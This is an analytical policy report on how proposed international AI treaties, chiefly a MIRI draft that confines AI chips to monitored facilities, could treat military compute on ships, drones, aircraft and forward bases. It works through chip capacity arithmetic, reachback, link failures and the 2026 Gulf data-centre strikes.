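# Deployed, mobile and edge military AI compute under agreements that confine AI chips to monitored facilities

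## AI chips and the proposal to gather them in monitored facilities

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that artificial intelligence models perform. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. One would require states to keep nearly all their AI chips in declared facilities, where foreign inspectors could check what the chips are doing. Armed forces also use AI chips on ships, aircraft, vehicles and satellites and at forward bases, where such facilities cannot exist. An agreement would have to exempt these chips, ban them or find another way to check them. Few published works explicitly address this question.

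A current AI model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters. Running it requires multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous batches. An ordinary processor handles a few at a time, whereas an AI chip has circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, with a large store of fast memory beside them. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). There is no sharp line between AI chips and consumer GPUs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the best consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as chips made specially for AI.

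The same chip can be used for both training and inference. Training creates a model or changes its parameters. The computer gives the model examples or tasks, measures how well it did, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, without changing its parameters. A crew that uses a model to pick out ships in a radar image is doing inference. Training a frontier model is a much larger job. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that it takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and that the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

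### Measuring computation

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total has become the usual proxy for how capable the resulting model will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the main example in what follows, proposes writing this proxy into a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, would prefer to limit training by what the trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models.

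Computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, however, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The link is even weaker for newer models that gain ability from longer computation at inference. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms as well as computation, though they concede that restricting research is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

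FLOP measures a total number of operations, while a chip's capacity is a rate, commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that work at different precisions, one multiplies each chip's rate (in trillions of operations per second) by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A hypothetical module for a military vehicle that performs 400 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 400 × 8 = 3,200, about a fifth of the H100's score, so five such modules amount to roughly one H100-equivalent.

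The size of a training run is computing capacity multiplied by time. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's speed, but gets only half of the chips' theoretical output, which cancels the doubling. A thousand H100-equivalents then deliver 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in just under twelve days. A hundred thousand would take less than three hours, and a single one would take 32 years.

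### From a limit on training to a rule about location

Suppose two rival states promise not to train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Neither can observe the other's computations from outside. Satellites can identify a large data centre by its size, waste heat and power lines, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site of that size needs 7 megawatts for the chips alone.) But Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. Testing a rival's public AI products would not settle whether it had kept its promise, because it could leave a forbidden model unreleased.

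Of the three main inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing hardware), only hardware is a physical asset, and Harack and colleagues argue that this makes it the easiest to control verifiably. Electricity is also physical, but it has many other uses. Chips also have a very narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine needed to make them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave a few plants.

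Existing chips are harder to account for, because counting future production does not cover them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China is also building its own supply chain. Whether a forbidden run is possible depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, not their share of the world's total.

Counting chips is also not enough. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must show that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The first task requires some kind of access to the chips or to devices attached to them. For the second, the verifier needs to know that no large collection of chips is missing from the declarations. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors must know where the chips are and be able to reach them. Methods for chips to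 report their own activity remotely are immature, and an owner who does not want to be monitored can decline the software update that would enable the reporting. Because inspectors cannot see computation directly, a limit on it becomes a rule about where chips are kept.

Gathering the chips is also meant to deter breakout, in which a state uses its permitted chips for forbidden training before others can react. Other states can more easily watch and disable chips that sit together in known places. Military planners will see that this makes the chips easier to attack.

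The case for gathering chips depends on the available technology. Scher and colleagues accept that gathering might be unnecessary if there were another dependable way to monitor chips, but they think the only alternative at present is to destroy them. They estimate that hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or on a chip that report, limit or disable its use, might be secure enough after another two to five years of development. Building them into new chips or retrofitting them to old ones would take further time. If they are right, the rule on location would be temporary, but it would have to stay if a capable state could break the mechanisms.

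### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a proposal that turns this reasoning into treaty articles. MIRI is a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. No state has adopted the proposal, and the four wrote at the time that the political will for it did not exist.

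Its purpose is to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They believe that developers are on course to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it, and they want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. These two would form the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. Under the draft's rules on training, the size of a run determines what a state may do:

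| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run beforehand; inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Developers have publicly released the parameters of many of these models and cannot take them back. This is why there is a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which lets people keep using such models but not substantially improve them. For runs in the monitored band, a state would have to show the Technical Body all the training code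 and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

The draft does not discuss armed forces here, but its wording applies to them. A navy could adapt a published model to its own sonar recordings without announcing it if the work used less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, it would have to show the recordings to the Technical Body's staff and get both inspectors' consent. The Technical Body may also grant carve-outs for safe activities. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and they do not include military uses.

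To make the limits on training enforceable, the draft would require every set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility declared to the Technical Body. At that threshold, a forbidden training run would take about two years. The largest data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Covered sets below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into a larger site, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud computing customers already do.

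The article gives states 120 days to find and consolidate all covered chips. Under an appendix, monitoring would begin on the first day at sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and by the tenth day at those above 1,000, but the search for sets between 16 and 100 could run for two years. The two schedules conflict, most of all for small sets, and the longer search period shows that the authors expect these to be difficult to find.

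Further articles would put chip factories under monitoring, restrict research on AI algorithms and chip design, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections of suspected sites at short notice. As a last resort, states could use cyber operations or military force against a project aimed at superintelligence. A withdrawing state would give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its covered chips before leaving.

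All of this applies to military and civilian chips alike, because the draft defines a covered set by its computing capacity, regardless of who owns it or what it is for. Scher and colleagues foresee that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so one paragraph allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment and less physical access for foreigners. This changes how inspectors check a declared facility, but the chips must still be kept in one.

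The draft allows inference with existing models, and its authors want it to continue. Yet on a plain reading, a warship with 20 H100-equivalents that only ever ran finished models would comply with the training rules but breach the location rule as soon as it left port, unless the ship itself somehow counted as a declared facility.

### Other proposals

Of the 2025 schemes considered here, only the MIRI draft relies on gathering chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to use state-of-the-art chips for excessively risky training. The agreement would rely on tracking chips, each of which would have a unique digital identity. Baker and colleagues likewise want to account for chips wherever they are, and count a collection as large-scale even if its owner has spread it over many sites. They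 describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They deal only with the use of thousands of chips over months, so a few chips on a vehicle fall outside their scope. They do list limits on specialised military models as one rule that states might wish to verify, but caution that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

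Harack and colleagues come closest to addressing chips that move. They describe pooling chips in neutral data centres, jointly controlled by the parties, as an option that states could adopt gradually. They judge that rules on computation in data centres could become verifiable within about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, because states will not show rivals how their weapons work. Their pessimism concerns detailed rules on how such devices behave. Checking only that the chips inside are not used for training would be a narrower task. They also recommend research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while some form of monitoring continued.

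## What counts as deployed military compute

Deployed compute consists of the AI chips that armed forces carry on ships, aircraft, vehicles, drones and satellites, or place at temporary or forward sites. Military documents usually use the term "tactical edge" for this kind of computing. According to the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *More Stable Networks Among DOD Cloud Goals for Outside US*, it means putting processing power overseas, as close as possible to the people fighting. That definition includes permanent buildings abroad, so it is too broad to determine what a treaty could inspect. The important distinction for an agreement that gathers chips into declared facilities is whether a chip stays at one address where inspectors can find it.

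By this test, a server on a destroyer counts as deployed compute even while the ship is in port, because any address declared for the server would be out of date once the ship sailed. An identical server in the basement of a naval headquarters doesn't count, because its address stays the same.

The definition does not depend on what the chips do. Chips in the field may train models as well as run finished ones. The Department of Defense's *Outside the Continental United States (OCONUS) Cloud Strategy* (2021), which sets out how American forces abroad should get computing power, calls for forces to refine machine-learning algorithms locally, because relying on systems in the United States adds delay and depends on links that may fail. If the refining changes a model's parameters, it counts as training under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues.

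Such jobs can be very small. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computing module for robots and vehicles, has about a quarter of an H100's capacity. On the same efficiency assumptions as before, it would have to run for about fifteen months to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft requires a report. A server with eight H100s would take fifteen days. Retraining on a drone's module would therefore stay well below the threshold, while a ship carrying such a server could cross it during a single voyage.

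### Data centres on military bases

Much military computing will take place in ordinary data centres on army land. In March 2026 the US Army conditionally selected two companies to build and run hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that cloud companies use. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres (560 hectares) at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, owned by funds managed by KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres (486 hectares) at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for everything, including dismantling. The Army's announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, projects initial operations in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and 2029 at Dugway. It also states that the deal is not final, since the selection only opened exclusive negotiations over the leases.

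The Army would provide land for commercial data centers in exchange for access to computing power, Task & Purpose reports in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power") cites a *Financial Times* report that each project would cost about $2 billion.

An agreement could treat both sites like any other large data centre, because they cannot move and the Army has announced where they will be. Inspection would be more delicate under the Army's later plans. On 19 November 2026 it invited proposals for power plants, with or without data centres, at nine more installations. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) notes that the Army's first preference for any data centre among them is a secure facility that can handle classified work. Inspectors there might have to work under the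 MIRI draft's lighter rules for sensitive sites. But the locations would still be known, since the leases would run for 25 years, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026).

A fixed military machine can fit in a single rack. In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, opened an NVIDIA computer with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which Military Times' *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (2026) calls the most powerful in the Pentagon. It runs on the school's existing power and water supply, and students and staff will use it to train models as well as run them. Scher and colleagues give a closely related 72-chip NVIDIA server as an example of a set of chips that would have to be in a declared facility. A navy might put a machine of this type in a ship with enough power and cooling, and the same chips would then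 be deployed compute.

### Military use of a distant cloud

Armed forces also use AI models that run on chips far away. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* reports that the US Department of Defense has made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to provide advanced AI on its classified networks. It also reports the department's claim that more than 1.3 million people used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. An officer can query such a service from a laptop that has no AI chip, because the computation happens in a data centre. This is called reachback, and it does not add to deployed compute, however heavily forces rely on it. A treaty could cover the chips involved by covering the data centre.

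The announced agreements on classified AI cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's grades for secret and more closely restricted data. The grade determines how sensitive the data may be but not where the chips are, so the announcements are easy to misread as evidence of deployed compute. Military & Aerospace Electronics, a magazine for firms that would sell rugged computers, forecasts that the agreements will increase demand for them in aircraft, ships and vehicles, but this does not show how many have been installed.

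Some equipment falls into a category between the home data centre and the ship. *DISA OCONUS Cloud* (Villasana, 2024) describes how the Pentagon's strategy divides cloud computing into strategic, operational and tactical tiers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides the Pentagon's networks, offers a private cloud in Hawaii, Japan and Europe. It also runs the Joint Operational Edge, which places Amazon's cloud hardware at sites in the Indo-Pacific so that work can continue when the link to Amazon's own data centres fails.

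If this hardware stands in a permanent building, it is in effect a small fixed data centre, and its owner could declare it. If soldiers can load it onto a lorry when the fighting shifts, it is deployed compute. Villasana contrasts the Joint Operational Edge with less robust tactical deployments, which suggests that the Joint Operational Edge belongs with the fixed sites. Under the Department of Defense's strategy, a host nation must agree to any American data centre on its soil, but the department requires full control of it. Foreign inspectors would presumably need the consent of both governments.

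### Modules, servers and racks

The smallest deployed units are modules, each with a processor, a GPU and memory on a circuit board that fits in a hand. The Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone, carries one from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family, according to Skydio's *Datasheet Dock for X10D*. The drone uses AI to avoid obstacles and identify targets, and the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* notes that these functions need no internet connection. The US Army buys the X10D for platoons to scout and find targets, according to its *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025).

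DroneXL's *Skydio X10* lists a second processor in the related X10 model, a Qualcomm Snapdragon 865, which is a mobile phone chip. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips includes neural processing units, which current phones contain. Read literally, that definition means nearly every soldier with a recent phone carries deployed compute, though one phone's capacity is negligible.

Larger modules go into vehicles and bigger uncrewed craft. The Taiwanese company 7STARLAKE offers the NV500, a rugged computer built around the commercial Jetson Thor, for defence, aerospace and autonomous systems (Military Embedded Systems, *7STARLAKE Unveils NV500 Military Jetson Thor Computer for AI-Driven Defense Applications*). Mobility Engineering's *COTS Edge AI Accelerators for SWaP-C Constrained Defense and Space Systems* (2026) describes how commercial accelerators and newer AI models are together reshaping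 computing on vehicles and satellites. Inspectors at a chip factory could count such modules, but they could not tell which would end up in a drone and which in a warehouse robot.

Many military vehicles and aircraft use computer cards that slide into a standard chassis. EIZO Rugged Solutions makes GPU cards in this format for AI, video analysis and radar control, according to Military Embedded Systems' *GPGPU processing cards focused on AI, sensor workloads at the edge*. The draft would count these cards even when they do only conventional radar processing, which is not AI, because its test is whether an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI models.

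Scher and colleagues would like to refine their definition of AI to exclude obviously safe systems, and they name image recognition as an example. Much of what a reconnaissance drone does with its module is image recognition, but the rule on location would still cover the module because it applies to chips whatever software they run.

A ship or a command post has room for full servers. In 2022 Aaron Weis, then the US Navy's chief information officer, called a ship at sea one of the best use cases for computing at the tactical edge, according to AFCEA's *Defense CIOs Look to the Tactical Edge*, which puts the fleet at about 300 ships. One such server is the Warhorse, a rack-mounted model built to military standards by the American company Systel. It uses NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for inference, processing intercepted signals, and command and control, according to Military Embedded Systems' *PRODUCT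 OF THE WEEK*.

The compute in an actual delivery to a military user is harder to estimate. In a press release, Saitech (2026) describes a liquid-cooled rack that it configured for a US Army intelligence unit. The rack holds ten servers and has shock-resistant features so that soldiers can transport it. Saitech calls it a million-dollar solution but does not name the chips or say whether the servers contain GPUs. The rack would amount to 40 H100-equivalents if each server held four H100s, but to almost none if the servers held only CPUs.

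Aircraft also carry larger equipment. 7STARLAKE has announced a liquid-cooled AI server for them (Military Embedded Systems, *7STARLAKE Introduces F50 Airborne Liquid-Cooled AI Super Server*). But advertising for military hardware does not always distinguish AI chips from other equipment. One Stop Systems promises "datacenter performance" at the edge in a sponsored article (Military Embedded Systems, *EXHIBITOR PROFILE*, 2026), but its device on the US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft is a storage array. The array weighs 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and has four removable canisters that hold 50 to 100 terabytes each. Other computers can analyse the sensor data stored on it during flight. The article does not identify the chips in those computers, and the storage alone would add nothing to the aircraft's total in H100-equivalents.

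The largest deployed units are container clusters, which armed forces can set up at a forward base with their own power and cooling equipment.

### Capacity on the draft's measure

Manufacturers' advertised figures overstate these systems' capacity on the treaty's measure, sometimes by a large margin. NVIDIA advertises the Jetson T5000, the stronger of its two Thor modules, at 2,070 trillion operations per second. Comparing that figure with the H100's 989 trillion would wrongly suggest that the module equals about two H100s.

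The comparison fails for two reasons. First, the advertised rate is for 4-bit numbers, which a chip can process about four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Second, it is a "sparse" rate. NVIDIA's chips can skip some operations when a model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern, and the advertised rate includes the skipped operations, which doubles it. The MIRI draft bases a chip's score on the rate without sparsity. NVIDIA lists the T5000 at 517 trillion non-sparse operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the T5000's score is 517 × 8 = 4,136. Dividing by the H100's score of 15,824 gives 0.26 H100-equivalents, one eighth of the naive result.

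A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How the 2070 TFLOPs of Jetson AGX Thor(T5000) is calculated?* reached the same answer from the number of processing cores and their clock speed. The calculation gives 258 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 0.26 of the H100's rate. At a power limit of 120 watts, this falls to 227 trillion, or 0.23. A vehicle that cannot supply or cool the module at full power would get less from it.

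The X10D's data sheet lists a Jetson Orin without specifying the version, so we can only give a range for its computing speed. NVIDIA rates the strongest version, the AGX Orin 64GB, at 275 trillion sparse and 138 trillion non-sparse 8-bit operations per second. Its headline figure for the weakest version is 34 trillion. If that is also a sparse rate, the non-sparse rate is 17 trillion.

| System and task | AI chips | Memory | Power | Score (trillions of operations per second × bits) | H100-equivalents (score ÷ 15,824) |
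|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X10D drone: navigation, reconnaissance | One Jetson Orin, version not specified | 4 to 64 GB | Up to 60 W | From 17 × 8 = 136 to 138 × 8 = 1,104 | 0.009 to 0.07 |
| 7STARLAKE NV500 computer: defence and autonomous systems | Jetson Thor; range assumes one T4000 or T5000 | Up to 128 GB | Up to 130 W | From 300 × 8 = 2,400 to 517 × 8 = 4,136 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Systel Warhorse server: inference, signals, command and control | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
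| Saitech rack: work of an Army intelligence unit | Ten servers, chips not named | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 40 × 15,824 = 632,960 if each server held four H100s | Almost 0 to 40 (hypothetical) |
| For comparison: a data-centre server | Eight H100s | 640 GB | 5,600 W for the chips alone | 8 × 15,824 = 126,592 | 8 |

The power and memory figures for the two modules are for the strongest version in each family, except the 4 GB figure, which is the low end of the Orin range.

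These two Jetson modules count for much more by memory than by speed. The draft limits both the computing capacity and the accelerator memory of undeclared sets, and it assigns 80 GB to each H100. NVIDIA lists the Jetson Thor with 128 GB, so the module counts as 1.6 H100s by memory, six times its count by speed. The AGX Orin 64GB counts as 0.8 H100s by memory and only 0.07 by speed. Both modules use ordinary low-power memory that the GPU shares with the main processor, while an H100 has its own, much faster memory. The draft's definition leaves open whether shared memory counts, which would matter to negotiators for a navy with many small modules.

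Which chips count as one set is also unclear. The draft adds chips together if they are physically in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform work together. One of its examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building, so servers in different compartments of one ship would presumably also form a single set. The last condition has no minimum speed, so drones that share a computing task by radio could also count as one set while they are doing so. The table lists each platform's own capacity, which may therefore be smaller than the capacity of the set a treaty would count.

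### What armed forces do not publish

The performance figures above are manufacturers' peak rates, and nobody has published measurements of these systems in military service. Military use of the chips is better documented for the X10D than for the other AI computers in the table, because the drone's maker names the module and the Army confirms that it buys the drone. The announcements of the NV500 and the Warhorse show what armed forces could buy, but they are weaker evidence of what those forces have.

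The largest gap is in quantities, since no armed force appears to publish how many AI chips it has in the field. Published orders occasionally allow an estimate for one type of equipment. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* records that the Army ordered more than 2,500 X10D drones in March 2026. At 0.009 to 0.07 H100-equivalents each, 2,500 drones would have about 20 to 175 H100-equivalents. The range is entirely due to not knowing which Orin module the drones carry. Public information doesn't allow even a range for warships, because it gives the number of ships but not the number of AI chips on each one. If each of 300 ships carried one eight-chip H100 server, they would have 2,400 H100-equivalents in total, more than ten times the highest estimate for the drones.

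European forces buy some of the same equipment. Army Technology's *Skydio X10D sUAS, USA* reports that Norway placed an initial $9.4 million order for Skydio drones in July 2025 and that its armed forces have begun to receive the X10D. It also reports a contract with Spain's defence ministry. The estimate for the drone therefore applies to other armies too, but it does not cover what European manufacturers build into their own systems.

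The Chinese armed forces are a more serious omission. Every system in the table whose chip is known uses an American design. China is building its own supply chain, so NVIDIA data sheets are a poor guide to what a Chinese ship or vehicle carries. The United States and China would lead the proposed coalition, and each would need an estimate of the other's deployed compute before agreeing to leave any of it outside declared facilities.

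## Why this compute cannot sit in a declared facility

The simplest way to fit deployed compute into the MIRI draft would be for ships, aircraft and forward bases to leave their AI chips in a declared data centre at home and use them over a satellite or cable link, an arrangement called reachback. The military objection is that some inference has to happen near the sensor, because the data are too bulky to send or the answer would arrive too late, and that an enemy can jam or cut the link or attack the data centre. If a state instead kept the chips in the field and declared them there, it would reveal where its units are.

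Officers, analysts and manufacturers make the points about sensors, links and targets without any treaty in mind. The point about location comes from applying the draft's reporting duties to ships, aircraft and forward bases, although its articles do not mention them.

### Delay and data volume

A high-definition drone camera produces about 10 megabits of video per second, according to a Carnegie Mellon University study cited in *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026), an essay for the Atlantic Council think tank. A terminal for Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine's forces depend on, can send 10 to 30 megabits per second, enough for one to three video feeds. A unit sending 100 feeds to a distant data centre would therefore need 34 to 100 terminals. If a chip on each drone analyses the video instead, the drone only has to send the results. A message giving the type, position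 and time of a sighting might take 1,000 bits, one ten-thousandth of the data in a second of video.

Commanders can reduce the data load without putting chips in the field by watching video from only a few drones. Kaluderovic accepts that nobody would stream video from every drone in a large swarm, but argues that even a few feeds, added to the signals that coordinate the other drones, would create a bottleneck.

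Delay is a weaker reason for most tasks, though obstacle avoidance does have to run on board. Starlink adds 25 to 60 milliseconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers up to 1.2 metres in that time, which is enough to hit a branch. An analyst who wants a summary of the day's intercepted messages will not notice the wait. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that AI tools could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The delay on a working link is negligible compared with savings like that.

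An anecdote in the same article is less persuasive than it first appears. In 2006 Tyler Sweatt, then a soldier at an outpost in eastern Afghanistan, received sensors disguised as rocks that were supposed to warn of anyone approaching. About a day and a half after a gunfight, he got a call telling him that people were coming to the fight. The data had gone to the United States for processing and back. No satellite link takes a day and a half, so most of the delay must have come from how people and machines in the United States handled the data. Faster processing there could have removed that delay.

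Sweatt now runs a software company, and much of the public case for field computing comes from people with something to sell. Dan Wright told The Washington Times that the armed forces should "stockpile AI in a box" around the world. He is the chief executive of Armada, which makes such boxes and is worth $2 billion, according to KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*. Crystal Group, which builds rugged computers, sponsored Military Embedded Systems' *AI at the edge* (2026), which calls latency one of the biggest barriers to using AI effectively but gives no measurements.

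Their interest does not make the claim false. Kaluderovic's figures come from a university and from Ookla, a company that measures network speeds, and the arithmetic on video is correct. Some buyers agree. After the US Navy tested Armada's Galleon, a transportable data centre, in an exercise in 2025, Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello said that such equipment helped his forces operate at sea. He did not say how much computing a ship needs, which is what matters for a treaty.

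Tasks that cannot wait for a reply from a distant data centre, such as avoiding obstacles or following a vehicle in a video, mostly run on modules with a fraction of an H100's capacity. The largest models, which need a whole server or more, are mainly useful for staff work that can tolerate a short delay. A ship is an intermediate case, because it collects data from many sensors at once and they must share its satellite links. Delay and data volume are therefore good reasons to put small chips near sensors, but the case for putting data-centre servers in the field depends much more on whether a link will be available.

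### When the link fails

Ukraine's experience offers evidence both for and against relying on remote data centers. By mid-2022 it had moved more than ten petabytes of data to Western cloud providers, and Kaluderovic credits this with keeping the state running under missile attack. She also warns that Russian forces can jam Starlink's ground terminals locally, and cites a Reuters report that a global Starlink outage in July 2025 disrupted Ukraine's military communications. If Ukraine lost Starlink entirely, she expects its current way of fighting to collapse within days.

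That is a forecast, and the essay's most vivid evidence is an invented scenario in which a swarm of 800 drones loses its link to the cloud after 18 minutes and keeps attacking targets that have already moved. In practice, Ukraine has fought for years using distant computing and commercial satellites, so the links have worked often enough to be worth having. But a force that cannot function without those links still gives its enemy an obvious target.

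Cables are vulnerable too. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). In March 2026 the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, another cable route, were in conflict zones at the same time. A warship may also cut its own link, because an enemy can find the ship by its radio transmissions. A captain who depended on a data centre ashore would have to choose between using AI and staying hidden.

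Armed forces are preparing for such interruptions. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Marines are considering networks that would keep AI tools working when the cloud is unavailable. The supplier is a software company, Ditto, so the caution about sellers applies here too.

However, the US military used reachback heavily in the Iran war. Several news organisations reported that it used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes. Kahn notes that Claude runs in Amazon's data centres, so even work close to choosing targets can depend on distant chips, at least against Iran. The communication links would be harder to maintain in a war against Russia or China.

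A unit could also fall back on a smaller model when its link fails. Andreas Hellander, whose company Scaleout sells software for AI on scattered devices, describes this arrangement in the TechRadar article *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. A disconnected device keeps running its last approved model and stores its findings until the link returns. The model needs to be good enough for the length of the interruption, so it may be far smaller than the best one available.

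Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits can greatly reduce the hardware it needs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 GB of memory if each parameter is an 8-bit number, so it just fits into the 80 GB of a single H100. With 4-bit numbers it takes 35 GB and would fit into a Jetson Thor module, though it would run more slowly there. The RAND researchers also caution that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military applications.

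Smaller models would reduce the number of AI chips a ship has to carry, but it would still need some. A navy that expected to lose its communication links for weeks in a war with a major power would also want something better than a fallback for that period. It is uncertain how much better it would have to be, and a government negotiating an exemption would have reason to exaggerate.

### The Gulf strikes

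On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the research body Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

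AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers can survive the loss of a zone. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. About 60 cloud services failed or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps across the region lost service. Water used to put out fires caused further damage.

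In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). The company acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its spare capacity was designed to withstand.

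Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on this, and Kahn notes that nobody outside knows whether the attacks affected American military computing. The Washington Times cites analysts who say the United States also attacked data centres in the war.

Data centres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open, where an attacker can hit them instead of the servers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that destroying some of the chillers can shut down a whole site. AI data centres are usually much larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

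The strikes are good evidence that a force should not rely on a data centre within easy range of its enemy, but weaker evidence that it needs chips on its ships. They hit commercial buildings in the Gulf, with security designed to keep out people on the ground. According to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, most customers in Bahrain moved their work to other AWS regions before the Bahrain region went offline. A navy could likewise use data centres in its home country, but it would depend on longer links. Field equipment is also exposed to attack, although a ship can move and defend itself.

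After the strikes, the UAE began to consider dispersing a planned AI complex over several sites and building parts of it underground. The MIRI draft would allow an underground data centre but discourage dispersal. It would bar states from keeping AI chips in so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them all, and would let the Technical Body order further consolidation. Even for fixed data centres, dispersal can help protect against attack but makes inspection harder.

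Most military computing could still sit in declared facilities. Besides the American sites already described, the Army has sought proposals for data centres at Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, and the Air Force offered land at five bases in 2025, as Task & Purpose reports. All of these are in the United States, where an enemy's short-range drones would have difficulty reaching them. A single site with 7 megawatts for its chips can hold about four times the 2,400 H100-equivalents of the hypothetical 300-ship fleet. An exemption for deployed compute could therefore be small relative to the whole, and it would not need to cover an army's data centres at home.

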